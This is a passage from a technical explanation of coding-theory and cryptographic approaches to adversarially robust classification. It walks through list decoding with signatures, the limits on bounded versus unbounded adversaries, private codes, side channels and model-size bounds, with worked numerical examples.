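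The masked copy is a one-symbol message in a codeword of 207 symbols, and it survives any 102 changes. If the data source encoded b in the same way without the mask, the classifier could recover the label even against a computationally unbounded adversary, with no signature, key or list decoder. The same holds for longer labels. With unique decoding, a label of k symbols needs k + 2B symbols to survive B changes, whereas the separate codeword for the key needs κ + 2B symbols, in addition to those for the signed label.

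Signing the label takes more space than necessary to protect it in this task, but Garg and colleagues wanted a label that was safe from bounded adversaries and exposed to unbounded ones, so that they could compare the model sizes needed in the two cases. List decoding does save space if the classifier gets the verification key from somewhere the adversary cannot reach, as the receiver does in Micali and colleagues' scheme.

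## When can an unbounded adversary add a competing valid entry?

The classifier for the 2022 task makes a mistake only if its list contains a pair with the wrong label that passes verification. To add such a pair, an adversary needs a valid signature on the wrong label, and the false pair's codeword must be close enough to the original codeword for the adversary's budget to cover the distance. An adversary with unlimited computing time can forge the signature, but its budget does not increase.

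### Finding a signature on the wrong label

A valid signature on the wrong label always exists, because the key that signed the label b could equally have signed 1 − b.

An unbounded adversary can find a competing valid entry by exhaustive search, as Garg and colleagues note. The one-bit scheme uses 128-bit signatures, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ strings to try. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second could need ten trillion years, but an unbounded adversary has no limit on computing time.

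The search depends on public verification. Langberg's private codes, which Micali and colleagues discuss as a variant of their own scheme, use a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. The sender attaches a tag that only someone with the key can check. An adversary can list every possible tag but cannot determine which one the receiver will accept, even with unlimited computing time. In the 2022 task, a key stored in the classifier would not be secret, because the adversary receives the whole classifier.

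### How near the false codeword must be

Let c be the original codeword and c′ the codeword of the false pair, and suppose they differ in D positions. Write B for the budget and r for the list-decoding radius. The adversary delivers a string w that differs from c in at most B positions, and the decoder lists c′ only if w differs from it in at most r positions. The triangle inequality gives

D ≤ d(c, w) + d(w, c′) ≤ B + r.

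A false pair whose codeword is further away than B + r can therefore never appear on the list.

If D is at most B + r, the adversary can always get the false pair onto the list by copying symbols of c′ into positions where the two codewords differ. Each copy increases w's distance from c by one and reduces its distance from c′ by one, so the false pair is on the list after D − r copies. Any other change uses budget without bringing w closer to c′.

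The 2022 classifier may output any valid entry, so a second one is enough to put the label at risk. A more careful classifier could output the valid entry whose codeword is nearest to the received string w. To defeat this rule, the adversary must bring w at least as close to c′ as to c. After t changes, w is still at least D − t positions from c′, so the adversary needs D − t ≤ t, or at least D/2 changes.

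A Reed-Solomon code with n = 900 and k = 100 has a minimum distance of 801, so any two different codewords differ in 801 to 900 positions. Its Johnson radius is 600.

| Distance D between the codewords | Changes that put the false pair on the list, D − 600 | Changes that make it at least as near as the original, D/2 rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 801 | 201 | 401 |
| 850 | 250 | 425 |
| 900 | 300 | 450 |

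The full budget of 600 changes is enough in every row. An adversary with a smaller budget could threaten the 2022 classifier by changing 22 to 33 per cent of this codeword, but would have to change 45 to 50 per cent to defeat the nearest-entry rule.

This advantage disappears if the designer knows the adversary's budget B and sets the radius r equal to it, because both conditions then become D ≤ 2B. With a budget of 350, for example, the decoder can list a false pair only if D is at most 700, and no two codewords are that close. The nearest-entry rule helps when the designer has chosen a large radius without knowing the budget.

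A forged pair will usually be near the bottom row of the table. The 2022 task uses fields whose size is a power of two, and the smallest that can supply 900 evaluation points has 1,024 elements. Two unrelated codewords over this field have the same symbol at a given position with probability about 1/1,024, so on average they agree in fewer than one of the 900 positions. An unbounded adversary could search all the valid signatures on the wrong label for one with a nearer codeword, but the wrong label may have only one valid signature, as in the one-bit scheme with a one-to-one function.

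D is at most n for any signature the adversary finds, so the attack is certain to fit if B + r ≥ n. In the 2022 task, B and r both equal (1 − √R)n, so this condition holds for every rate R up to 1/4.

At higher rates, the adversary can succeed only if a codeword containing a valid signature on the wrong label happens to be close enough to the original. For a code of rate 0.36, the budget and radius are both 40 per cent of the codeword length, so the two codewords must agree in at least a fifth of their positions. The code contains pairs of codewords that close, since its minimum distance is about 64 per cent of the length. But if only one valid signature on the wrong label exists, its codeword will almost certainly be too far away, and the classifier will output the correct label even against an unbounded adversary.

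### Two valid pairs in six symbols

The six-symbol code modulo 7 from earlier shows both thresholds. Let the first message symbol be the label and the second the signature, and suppose that (0, 1) and (1, 4) are the only valid pairs under the key in a particular input. Their codewords are

- 1,2,3,4,5,6 for (0, 1), from the line y = x
- 5,2,6,3,0,4 for (1, 4), from the line y = 4x + 1.

The source sends the first codeword. The adversary finds the signature 4 in at most seven tries, since only seven signatures are possible. The two codewords agree only in the second position, so the distance between them is D = 5. With a decoding radius of 3, the false pair should enter the list after 5 − 3 = 2 changes. It should become nearer than the true pair after three changes, since 3 is the first whole number above 5/2.

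| Received string | Distance from the original | Distance from the false codeword | Valid entries on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,2,3,4,5,4 | 1 | 4 | (0, 1) |
| 1,2,3,4,0,4 | 2 | 3 | both, with (0, 1) nearer |
| 1,2,3,3,0,4 | 3 | 2 | both, with (1, 4) nearer |

No third line passes through three of the points in either of the last two strings, so the decoder returns exactly these two pairs.

The number of changes the adversary needs depends on the signature. If the only valid signature on label 1 were 1, the false line would be y = x + 1, which never meets y = x. The codewords would then differ in all six positions, and the adversary would need three changes to get the false pair onto the list. It could deliver 1,2,3,5,6,0, the string from the earlier example, which is equally far from both codewords. Any other signature on label 1 gives a line that crosses y = x at one of the six points,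 so two changes are enough.

### Overwriting a random half

The nearest-entry rule is only one way to choose between two valid pairs. A classifier might also look at which positions agree with which codeword, or at some feature of the signatures. Garg and colleagues rule out all such methods with the attack in their Theorem 29:

1. The adversary decodes the signed label to get b.
2. It finds a valid signature on 1 − b and encodes the false pair.
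3. It chooses half of the n positions at random and copies the false codeword's symbols into them.

For rates R below 1/4, the adversary overwrites n/2 positions, which is less than its budget of (1 − √R)n. With n = 900 and R = 1/9, it overwrites 450 positions and could have overwritten 600.

The delivered string takes a random half of its symbols from the first codeword and the rest from the second. If the source had signed 1 − b instead, the adversary would have started from the second codeword and overwritten a random half of it with the first. When the overwritten half is random, the half that remains is random too, so every possible mixture has the same probability in both cases. The mixture therefore contains no information about b, even for a decoder with unlimited computation.

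In the six-symbol example, the adversary can choose three positions to overwrite in 20 ways. Overwriting positions 4, 5 and 6 of the original gives 1,2,3,3,0,4. Overwriting positions 2, 5 and 6 gives 1,2,3,4,0,4, because the second symbol is the same in both codewords. If the source had sent 5,2,6,3,0,4 and the adversary had forged the pair (0, 1), the adversary could have produced the same two strings by overwriting positions 1, 2 and 3, or positions 1, 3 and 4. Each of the 20 strings has probability 1/20 whichever label the source signed. The nearest-entry rule outputs 0 for ten of them and 1 for the other ten, so it is right half the time.

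The adversary has to choose the positions at random. If it always overwrote the first half, a classifier could ignore that half and decode the second. When the codeword length is odd, as with the 153-symbol codeword in the previous section, the adversary can keep the two cases symmetric by overwriting 76 or 77 positions with equal probability.

The forged signature must also look like a genuine one. Suppose the one-way function g in the one-bit scheme maps exactly two strings to each published value. The source is equally likely to have picked either string as its signature. If the adversary always forged with the smaller string, the larger one would show that its label was genuine. The adversary can avoid this by picking at random among the strings that pass. For a general signature scheme, it can draw a random signing key that fits everything it has seen and use that key to sign 1 − b.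 Garg and colleagues assume that the adversary finds the signature the source would have made, which has the same effect.

They also state that the mixture is at distance exactly n/2 from both codewords. This is true only if the codewords differ in every position, since copying a symbol into a position where the codewords agree changes nothing. In general, each distance is at most n/2 and they sum to D. The proof still works, because both codewords remain within the decoding radius and the independence from b does not depend on the distances.

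The other parts of the input do not reveal the label b either. The seed, selector and verification key are independent of b. The masked copy contains b, but a classifier that stores too little of the long string s cannot remove the mask. Any such classifier is wrong with probability at least 1/2 minus a negligible amount.

The adversary knows the classifier, so it may do better against a particular one. Against the nearest-entry rule, it can copy slightly more than half of the positions and succeed on essentially every input. If the classifier instead outputs 0 whenever both labels have a valid signature, the adversary can change only the half of the labels that were originally 1.

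### When even a bounded adversary succeeds

Forging a second acceptable codeword is the only step in this attack that needs more than polynomial time. An adversary that got one some other way could carry out the other steps quickly. Micali and colleagues prove three impossibility results about a receiver that must output a single message. In all three, the adversary may change slightly more than half of the symbols, or slightly more than a quarter if the symbols are bits.

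Both thresholds come from the D/2 rule. Over a large alphabet, two codewords may differ in all n positions, so the adversary may need n/2 changes to reach the midpoint between them. Two unrelated binary codewords agree in about half their positions by chance, so n/4 changes are usually enough. More precisely, the Plotkin bound guarantees that any 2n + 1 strings of n bits include two that differ in fewer than n/2 positions.

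The first result concerns a sender and receiver that keep no state between messages. The adversary asks the sender to transmit a random message m and delivers its codeword unaltered. It then asks for a second random message m′ and delivers a string halfway between the two codewords. A receiver without memory cannot tell whether this string came from m or m′, because the sender could equally have sent them in the opposite order. Over a large alphabet, the receiver therefore fails with probability 1/2. This attack runs in polynomial time and works even if the sender and receiver share secret keys, because the sender made both codewords.

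For binary codes, the attack works only when the two codewords happen to be close. By the Plotkin bound, two random messages have close codewords with probability at least 1/(n(2n + 1)). For n = 1,000, this lower bound is about one in two million. The probability is still not negligible, because the bound shrinks only polynomially in n.

The counter in Micali and colleagues' scheme stops this attack. Their second result covers a sender without a secret, where the adversary can make the second codeword itself, as with the keyless codes described earlier. Over a large alphabet, one extra codeword gives the adversary a success probability of at least 1/2. For a binary code, the adversary encodes 2n further messages. At least two of the 2n + 1 codewords are close to each other, and the genuine one belongs to that pair with probability at least 2/(2n + 1). The receiver then picks the wrong message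 half the time, so the adversary succeeds with probability at least 1/(2n + 1), or about 1 in 2,000 for n = 1,000. Giving the receiver a secret does not help, and neither does a counter, because the adversary can copy the sender's current state.

The third result requires an unbounded adversary but allows the sender both a secret and a counter. The receiver keeps no state and has only public information, so the adversary can work out how it would respond to any string. Let w be a string halfway between the codewords of two messages m₁ and m₂. If the receiver outputs m₁ from w less than half the time, the adversary delivers w when the sender transmits m₁. If the receiver outputs m₁ at least half the time, the adversary delivers w when the sender transmits m₂.

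The adversary does not yet have the second codeword when the sender transmits m₁, so it searches every string within its budget for one that makes the receiver fail. Against the signature scheme with a counter, such a string could contain a forged entry with a later counter value. If the search finds nothing, the adversary delivers the first codeword unchanged and waits for the second. For binary codes it may need to wait for up to 2n + 1 messages, but it again succeeds with probability at least 1/2.

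### Why the 2022 task escapes these limits

The data source in the 2022 task keeps no counter and has no lasting secret, since anyone can generate a valid input with a fresh key pair. Yet the classifier recovers the label even after a bounded adversary has changed two-thirds of the codeword (102 of 153 symbols in the earlier example). This seems to contradict the results for senders without a secret or state.

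The results apply to the whole input. An adversary could generate a complete input with the opposite label and copy half of it over the original, including half of the verification key's codeword. Nothing would then show which key was genuine. In the example, this would take about 517 changes to the 1,034-symbol input, about five times the budget of 102. Within that budget the original key always survives, so a bounded adversary would still have to forge a signature.

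### A quarter of the bits

In *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, Guruswami and Smith (2018) showed that the limit of one quarter applies to much weaker adversaries than those of Micali and colleagues. The encoder can use fresh random bits that the adversary does not know in advance, but no shared key or signing key. The adversary treats each bit separately and does not need to look at the rest of the codeword.

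The argument uses a "swapping channel", which has a fixed string s built into it. At each position, the channel outputs either the transmitted bit or the corresponding bit of s, with equal probability. Sending a codeword c through a channel with string s therefore gives the same distribution of outputs as sending s through a channel with string c. If s is the codeword of another message, the decoder cannot tell which of the two messages the sender chose. This is the mixture from Theorem 29, with a coin flip at each position instead of a fixed number of copied symbols.

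Guruswami and Smith choose s by encoding a random message. At any position, two independently chosen codewords disagree with probability at most 1/2, and the channel changes the bit in half of these cases, so it changes at most n/4 bits on average. The decoder outputs the wrong message with probability approaching 1/2 as the number of possible messages grows.

Even if the channel changes n/4 bits on average, it can change more in some transmissions. To enforce a strict limit, the channel counts the bits it has changed and stops when it reaches the limit, which takes only about log n bits of memory. Suppose the limit is 30 per cent. Two random codewords differ in at most 55 per cent of their positions with probability at least 9 per cent. When they do, the channel rarely reaches the limit on a long codeword, and the decoder fails about half the time. The failure probability is therefore at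 least about 4.5 per cent, and making the codeword longer does not reduce it.

Limiting the adversary's computation further would not help, since this channel already computes very little. The scheme of Micali and colleagues can correct errors in nearly half of the bits because its codewords depend on a secret signing key, so the adversary has no suitable s to build into the channel.

A binary code without a secret cannot even reliably detect corruption once the adversary can change more than half of the bits. Silbak and Wichs point out in their paper on binary codes that the adversary can replace the codeword with that of another message. With noticeable probability, the two codewords differ in at most half of their positions, and the receiver then sees a valid codeword.

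Because of the limit at one quarter, Guruswami and Smith use list decoding for larger error fractions. For any error fraction p below 1/2, they construct codes with a rate close to 1 − H(p), where H is the binary entropy function. This is the highest rate possible against random noise, and at 30 per cent errors it is about 0.12. The designer must fix a polynomial limit on the size of the adversary's program in advance, and the code's running time grows with that limit.

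Guruswami and Smith's decoder returns a short list that very probably contains the original message. Unlike the list decoders described so far, it may leave out other messages near the received string. The list is still enough for a signature check, so, as Guruswami and Smith note, their codes also work in the scheme of Micali and colleagues. Adding a signing key lets the receiver recover a single message at nearly the same rate, even when the adversary changes more than a quarter of the bits.

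### A gap between the adversaries requires hard problems

Other learning tasks might separate the two adversaries without using signatures. In Theorem 18 of the 2019 paper, Garg and colleagues prove that any such separation implies that some problems in NP are hard on average.

Suppose that a learner's risk is at most α against bounded adversaries and at least β against unbounded ones with the same budget. The theorem has three further conditions:

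- The gap β − α is at least ε, where 1/ε grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size n.
- Labelled examples are easy to generate.
- It is easy to check whether an altered input is within the budget.

The learner must also run in polynomial time, because the proof uses it as a subroutine. Under these conditions, an efficient algorithm can generate hard Boolean formulas, which are logical expressions in true-or-false variables. Almost every formula has a satisfying assignment, a choice of values that makes it true, but a polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding one. Since assignments are easy to check, finding one is an NP problem that is hard on average, not just in rare worst cases.

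The proof turns the search for a harmful alteration into a formula. The generator trains a classifier f and draws a fresh input x with label y. An attack succeeds if it finds an x′ within the budget for which f(x′) ≠ y. Because checking a proposed x′ is quick, the standard Cook–Levin reduction can express this condition as a formula whose satisfying assignments each describe a successful attack. The formula is satisfiable with probability at least β, but an efficient algorithm can find a satisfying assignment with probability at most α plus a negligible amount.

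Suppose α is 10 per cent, β is 60 per cent and n is 100. These formulas are only weakly hard, because many have no solution and an efficient algorithm can solve some of the others. Garg and colleagues strengthen them in two stages.

In the first stage, the generator combines n/ε² = 400 formulas into one. A solution to the combined formula must contain solutions to at least 35 per cent of them, a threshold halfway between the two risks. On average at least 240 of the 400 have solutions, so the chance that fewer than the required 140 do is at most e⁻²⁵, or about one in 70 billion.

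No efficient algorithm can solve the combined formula with a probability above 5/6. If one could, someone with a new formula could hide it at a random place among 399 others they had generated. Whenever the algorithm succeeded, it would solve at least 35 per cent of the formulas, and it could not distinguish the new one from the rest. It would therefore solve the new formula with a probability of at least 5/6 × 35 per cent, or about 29 per cent, but a bounded adversary can achieve only 10 per cent.

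In the second stage, the generator requires solutions to 2n/ε = 400 combined formulas at once. The probability that all of them have solutions is still very close to 1. An algorithm that attempted each one separately would solve them all with probability at most (5/6)⁴⁰⁰, about 10⁻³². An established result on hardness amplification also makes the chance negligible for algorithms that work on all of them together.

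The theorem also implies that if efficient algorithms could solve NP problems on average, bounded adversaries would find harmful alterations nearly as often as they exist, in any task that meets its conditions. For example, they could find a signature on the wrong label.

Garg and colleagues left open whether a gap between the adversaries also implies that one-way functions exist. A one-way function g lets someone create a hard problem together with its answer, by choosing a string a and publishing g(a). The generator in Theorem 18 produces hard formulas without their solutions, which may be less useful for cryptography.

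In the signed tasks, whoever generates an input has the signing key, so they can create a successful attack by signing the wrong label. For randomised codes that go beyond unique decoding, the proof by Silbak and Wichs described earlier also yields one-way functions. An arbitrary learning task may offer no comparable way to produce a hard problem together with its solution.

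## What can still recover the label when the adversary can forge signatures?

Signatures cannot identify the original entry if the adversary has unlimited computing time, or if one-way functions do not exist. In some settings, the classifier can still recover the label because the data source adds redundancy, the model stores more information, or the source and the classifier share something that the adversary does not know when it alters the input.

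To compare the overhead, suppose the label has 100 symbols of 32 bits each, enough for a 400-character caption, and the adversary can change 200 symbols.

### A longer codeword

If the adversary's corruption budget is below half the code's minimum distance, unique decoding always recovers the label. It requires no key and no unproven assumption, but the caption needs 500 symbols, at most 200 more than with list decoding.

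The required codeword length rises faster if the adversary can change a fixed share p of the symbols, because a longer codeword then allows more changes. Unique decoding needs k/(1 − 2p) symbols, while list decoding up to the Johnson radius needs about k/(1 − p)².

| Share of the codeword changed | Unique decoding | List decoding to the Johnson radius |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 500 | 278 |
| 45% | 1,000 | 331 |
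| 49% | 5,000 | 385 |
| 60% | impossible | 625 |

Redundancy stops helping at a corruption rate of one half. Randomising the encoder does not raise this limit, because an unbounded adversary can carry out the attack that Silbak and Wichs describe against randomised codes.

### A larger model

Each input in the 2022 task contains a copy of the label b that survives every attack within the budget, but a mask hides that copy. The mask is the sum modulo 2 of the bits that the seed u and the selector v pick from s, an α-bit string shared by all inputs from the same data source.

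For example, let s be 10110010, and suppose u picks positions 1, 3, 4 and 6, which hold the bits 1, 1, 1 and 0. If v is 1110, it selects the first three of those bits, and the mask is 1 + 1 + 1 = 1 modulo 2. For the label 0, the masked copy is 1. A model that stores s can compute the mask and subtract it, but a model that lacks only the fourth bit of s cannot determine whether the mask is 0 or 1.

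The learner can work out s from training examples. These are unaltered, so each one reveals both b and the masked copy. Their sum is the mask, which gives one linear equation in the bits of s. In the example, the equation is that the first, third and fourth bits add up to 1. With enough examples, the learner can solve the equations in polynomial time.

Garg and colleagues state that a learner that stores the string can always recover the label, even against an unbounded adversary. They argue this only informally, for a simpler version of the task in which the selector covers the whole string. They do not prove it for the final task, though they prove the corresponding result for a different task.

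The missing proof looks short. The seed, the selector and the masked copy can each be recovered from their codewords even when the adversary uses its full budget. A classifier that uses only these three therefore gives the same output before and after an attack, so its error under attack equals its ordinary error. There are 2^α candidate strings, so a number of examples proportional to α/ε is enough for an error of ε, by a standard result on learning from a finite set of candidates.

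The adversary receives the whole model, including the string s, and already knows b, so s is not a secret key. The attack fails because the adversary cannot change enough symbols to destroy any of the three codewords. The protection therefore comes from redundancy. The larger model only overcomes an obstacle that the designer added to make small models fail.

In the task for which Garg and colleagues do prove an upper bound, the need for extra storage arises more naturally. Each input contains a random message in the clear and a second copy that is encoded and masked with part of a β-bit string. The label depends on the message and on a shorter, α-bit string. On unaltered inputs, the classifier can read the clear copy and needs only the shorter string. If an adversary overwrites the clear copy, the classifier also needs the longer string to read the masked copy.

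Both strings come from pseudorandom generators, which stretch a seed of λ bits into a much longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell from a random one. A learner with unlimited time can find the seeds and store just 2λ bits. A polynomial-time learner can succeed by storing α + β bits, and Garg and colleagues prove that it needs at least on the order of β/log λ bits to withstand attacks.

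### Why half the string is not enough

Garg and colleagues state in Theorem 29 that, for the signed task, a learner limited to α/2 bits of parameters cannot get its error below 1/3 against an unbounded adversary. The adversary forges a signature and mixes the two signed codewords, so the signed label reveals nothing about b. Recovering the label then depends on whether the model can remove the mask.

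**Entropy left after training.** The proof uses min-entropy to measure how unpredictable a string is. A string has h bits of min-entropy if the best single guess at it is right with probability 2^(−h). Before training, s is uniformly random and has α bits. A model with α/2 bits of parameters can take at most 2^(α/2) values. Someone who sees only the model can make one guess for each value, so their guesses cover at most 2^(α/2) of the 2^α possible strings. Their guess is therefore right with probability at most 2^(−α/2), however many examples the learner saw.

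That figure is an average, and some models may reveal more about s than others. But the probability that the learner produces a model leaving α/4 or fewer bits of uncertainty about s is at most 2^(−α/4), which is negligible.

**Sampling of positions.** The mask uses only n positions of s, and a model could have stored exactly those. To prevent this, the data source draws a fresh seed u for each input and feeds it to a sampler, a fixed function that turns a short seed into n positions. Salil Vadhan constructed samplers that almost preserve the proportion of min-entropy. Since s still has more than a quarter of its original min-entropy, the n sampled bits have more than n/5 bits, up to a negligible error. (The 2022 paper prints α/5 here, but n bits cannot have more than n bits of min-entropy.)

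Sampling also keeps the input short. Without it, the selector would need one bit for every bit of s, and the input would be as long as the model.

The inner product acts as a randomness extractor, which turns a partly unpredictable string into bits that are almost uniformly random. It adds up a random subset of the sampled bits, chosen by the selector v.

To see why it works, draw two strings x and x′ independently from the possibilities that remain for the sampled bits. If they differ, a random v selects an odd number of the positions where they differ with probability exactly 1/2. The two strings therefore give equal masks half the time and different masks half the time, and these cases cancel. Only the cases where x = x′ remain, and their probability is at most 2^(−h), where h is the min-entropy. Working this through gives

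average over v of (Pr[mask = 0] − Pr[mask = 1])² ≤ 2^(−h).

The difference between the two probabilities is therefore at most 2^(−h/2) on average. In the earlier example with n = 153, h is more than 30.6, so the difference is at most about 1 in 40,000.

The masked copy is therefore almost indistinguishable from a random bit to a model with at most α/2 bits. Nothing else in the altered input depends on b, so the classifier's error is at least 1/2 minus a negligible amount. The theorem's 1/3 is a convenient number below that. The proof averages over all strings s, so it shows that every such learner fails for at least one string. A learner could still do well on a few strings, such as the all-zeros string.

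Storing part of the string s helps little, because one unknown bit in the sum is enough to hide the mask. Suppose a model stores a random half of s and n is 153. Each sampled position is both missing from the model and included by the selector with probability 1/4. The chance that this happens at no position is 0.75¹⁵³, less than 1 in 10¹⁹. Even a model that stores 90 per cent of s can compute the whole mask for only about one in 2,600 inputs.

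The string can also be far longer than the input. Garg and colleagues give n = λ^0.1 and α = λ⁵ as an example, so α = n⁵⁰. Doubling n would multiply the storage by about 10¹⁵.

Other research links robustness to model size without any hidden string. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) defines a classifier's stability as the average distance from an input to the nearest one that it labels differently. If the training data are noisy and a classifier fits them more closely than any classifier of the same kind can fit the underlying distribution, it can be highly stable only if its parameter count is on the order of the number of training examples times the input dimension. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 150 million parameters, or fewer if the images effectively vary in fewer dimensions.

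This bound assumes that the data are spread out in a particular way, and it uses ordinary geometric distance instead of counting changed symbols. A stable classifier needs at least the size given by the bound, but a model of that size can still be unstable. In the signed task, by contrast, storing s is enough.

### A secret key shared in advance

In *Private codes or Succinct random codes that are (almost) perfect* (2004), Michael Langberg introduced private codes, in which the sender and receiver share secret bits. He proved that on the order of log n secret bits are necessary and sufficient to communicate against an adversary at the rates possible against random noise.

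*Scrambling Adversarial Errors Using Few Random Bits* (Smith, 2006) gives a simpler proof, in which an authentication tag computed from the message and the secret key replaces the signature in the codeword.

Suppose first that the label m is a single element of a field with q elements. The key consists of two random field elements a and e, and the tag is

t = am + e.

The adversary can read m and t but does not know the key. For every possible a, exactly one e gives the tag t, so all q values of a are still equally likely. A false pair (m′, t′) passes only if t′ = am′ + e. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

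a = (t′ − t)/(m′ − m),

which is a single value. Each false pair therefore passes with probability 1/q.

For instance, let q = 7, a = 3 and e = 5. Label 1 has the tag 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7, and label 2 has the tag 6 + 5 = 4. An adversary who sees label 1 with its tag knows only that the tag for label 2 is 1 + a, which could be any of the seven field elements.

A list of L entries contains at most L − 1 false pairs. The adversary must choose the received string, which determines the whole list, without knowing a. The probability that at least one false pair passes is therefore at most (L − 1)/q. Unlimited computing time does not help, because the adversary cannot tell which of the q equally likely values of a is correct.

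For a longer label, Smith uses the symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial:

t = m₁a + m₂a² + … + mₖaᵏ + e.

A false pair now passes for at most k values of a, since a polynomial of degree k takes any given value at most k times. The failure probability is therefore at most (L − 1)k/q. For the caption, the label and a 32-bit tag take 101 symbols, and a codeword of 402 symbols can still be decoded to a list of at most 67 entries after 200 changes. The receiver then fails with probability at most 66 × 100/2³², or about 1 in 650,000. Doubling the length of the tag adds one symbol to the codeword and reduces this probability to less than 1 in 10¹⁵.

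The shared key also lets the receiver correct errors in more than half of the codeword. For binary codes, it allows a higher rate too. With 10 per cent of the bits wrong, the best codes known to exist without a key have a rate of about 0.28, while private codes can reach 0.53. By Smith's formula, a codeword of a million bits with a failure probability of one in a billion needs a key of about 140 bits. An older method, which shuffles the bits with a secret random permutation, needs a key of about 20 million bits.

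Private codes with such short keys rely on binary list-decodable codes that nobody knew how to decode efficiently. Smith therefore gives an efficient version of the shuffling method, with a key slightly longer than the codeword. The sender permutes the bits and adds a random mask, so the adversary cannot tell which bits of the original codeword it is changing. Its errors then look random enough for an ordinary decoder to correct.

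Keeping the key secret is harder for a classifier than for two people exchanging messages. The adversary in the 2022 task receives the whole model, so a secret key can help only under a weaker threat model, such as when a company runs the classifier on its own servers and lets nobody inspect it. Even then, an adversary who can submit T altered versions of one input and see the results has up to T times the chance of success of a single attempt.

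Each key is also secure for only one use. If the source tags two different one-symbol labels with the same key, subtracting their equations reveals a, and then e. An adversary who can draw labelled examples would quickly find such a pair. The source and classifier therefore need a fresh key for every input and must agree on which one to use. Micali and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, because later messages decode incorrectly if the two sides stop using the same key. Sending the key's number with the input would help only if the classifier could still recover that number after the attack.

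The key can be reused if the tag comes from a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. But an adversary with unlimited computing power that has seen enough tags could search for the key, so this again requires assuming that the adversary's computing power is limited.

The source does not need a shared key if the adversary must choose its changes before seeing the codeword. *Explicit Capacity-achieving Codes for Worst-Case Additive Errors* (Guruswami and Smith, 2009) studies binary codes where the adversary knows the message and chooses which bits to flip, but does not know the encoder's random bits. If the code is linear, every false entry on the list differs from the original by an amount that depends only on which bits are flipped. The encoder adds a check value computed from the message and the random bits, and a change chosen without knowing those bits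 very probably fails the check. This protection does not work against an adversary who can read the whole input before altering it, as in the 2022 task.

### A short message on a noiseless side channel

The sender can also identify the right entry by sending extra information over a second channel that the adversary cannot corrupt. Guruswami (2003) shows in *List decoding with side information* that if the sender computes this information from the message without using randomness, and the receiver must never fail, almost the entire message has to go over the second channel.

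If the adversary can change half of the codeword, it can turn the codewords of any two labels into the same received string. Only the side information can then distinguish the two labels, so it must be different for every label and therefore as long as the label.

The side information can be much shorter if the source uses randomness and a small chance of failure is acceptable. For example, the source can treat the caption as a polynomial m(x) of degree at most 99, pick a random field element a, and send a and m(a) over the side channel. This takes 64 bits, compared with 3,200 for the caption. The classifier list-decodes the main codeword and keeps the entries whose polynomials equal m(a) at a.

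A false polynomial agrees with m at no more than 99 of the 2³² possible values of a. A codeword of 400 symbols gives a list of at most 101 entries, up to 100 of them false, so the probability that any false entry passes is at most 100 × 99/2³², or about 1 in 430,000.

Guruswami shows that side information whose length is logarithmic in the message length is enough in general. When the sender transmits many messages, the average amount per message can stay constant as the messages get longer. For binary codes that correct a fraction 1/2 − γ of errors, this average is 2 log(1/γ) bits plus a fixed term, or about 9 bits plus that term at 45 per cent errors.

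All of this requires the adversary to make its changes without knowing the side information. As Micali and colleagues point out, the side channel must either be private or deliver its message after the adversary has acted. If the adversary knows a in advance, it can use the false label

m′(x) = m(x) + x − a.

This polynomial has the same value as m at a, so it passes the check. The two codewords differ everywhere else, and overwriting half of one with the other puts both labels on the list. The attack takes so little computation that even a bounded adversary could carry it out.

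A delayed message needs no secrecy but makes the classifier wait, which would be a problem for a system that reads traffic signs in real time. The side channel is also pointless for short labels. Identifying one of 1,000 classes takes only 10 bits, so the source could send the class itself over the noiseless channel, without a code or secrecy.

Feedback from the receiver to the sender helps less with choosing from the list. *Efficient and rate-optimal list-decoding in the presence of minimal feedback* (Joshi, McMorrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the receiver sends a small amount of noiseless feedback that the adversary can also read. The sender uses it to estimate how many errors occurred, then transmits hashes that help correct them. The receiver still ends up with a list, but the decoding is efficient and achieves nearly the best possible rate for any alphabet, including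 binary, where no efficient method without feedback is known.

Unique decoding can also tolerate more corruption if the sender sees every received symbol. According to Joshi and colleagues, this feedback raises the limit for binary codes from a quarter of the bits to a third. But the sender has to adapt its transmission during the attack, which a data source cannot do once it has released a finished input.

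### The price of each remedy

The table compares the remedies for the 100-symbol caption when the adversary can make up to 200 changes. The secret-key and side-channel rows assume list decoding within the Johnson radius.

| Remedy | Input length in symbols | Also required | What the adversary must not know | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer codeword | 500 | nothing | nothing | none |
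| Stored string | over 1,300 | a model of about α bits | nothing | none once the model has the string |
| Secret key | 402 | 64 secret bits per input | the key | below 1 in 600,000 |
| Side channel | 400 | 64 noiseless bits per input | those bits, until it has made its changes | below 1 in 400,000 |

The stored string is so long because the seed and the selector each need a codeword of more than 400 symbols, on top of the 500 or more for the masked caption. A designer who only wants to protect the label would therefore choose the longer codeword, which gives the same guarantee with a shorter input and a smaller model.

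A secret key or a side channel would save about 100 symbols here, which seems too little to justify keeping something from the adversary. One of them is needed when an unbounded adversary can change more than half of the codeword, because of the limit that Micali and colleagues proved for receivers with no memory and only public information.

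## Can the method protect ordinary classifiers and data?

The guarantees so far apply only when the data source has the correct label and encodes it before the adversary acts. An ordinary photograph contains no encoded, signed label for a list decoder to recover. Adding one would require already having the correct label, which is what the classifier is meant to predict.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the 2022 paper. They prove that their effects occur in certain tasks but, like most earlier work of this kind, leave open whether they occur in real-world problems. In their 2019 paper, they also leave the question open for image classification, but they give two reasons for hope. First, the number of possible alterations grows exponentially with the length of the input, so a harmful one may exist and still be hard to find. Second, current methods for certifying a classifier's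 robustness assume an unbounded adversary, so certificates against bounded adversaries might cover larger changes.

A theorem about photographs would also have to take a different form. People still recognise a slightly altered photograph, so some classifier withstands small changes, whatever the adversary's computing power. Recognising photographs therefore cannot be a task in which every classifier fails against unbounded adversaries. A gap between bounded and unbounded adversaries could appear only among classifiers that are small enough to store or quick enough to learn.

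### Data with independent symbols

For one kind of data, limiting the adversary's computing time provably gives little protection. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, study inputs whose n symbols are statistically independent, such as a string of coin flips. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share μ of unaltered inputs. Their Theorem 3.3 describes a polynomial-time adversary that raises this share to ρ and changes, on average, at most

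(2/μ) × √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

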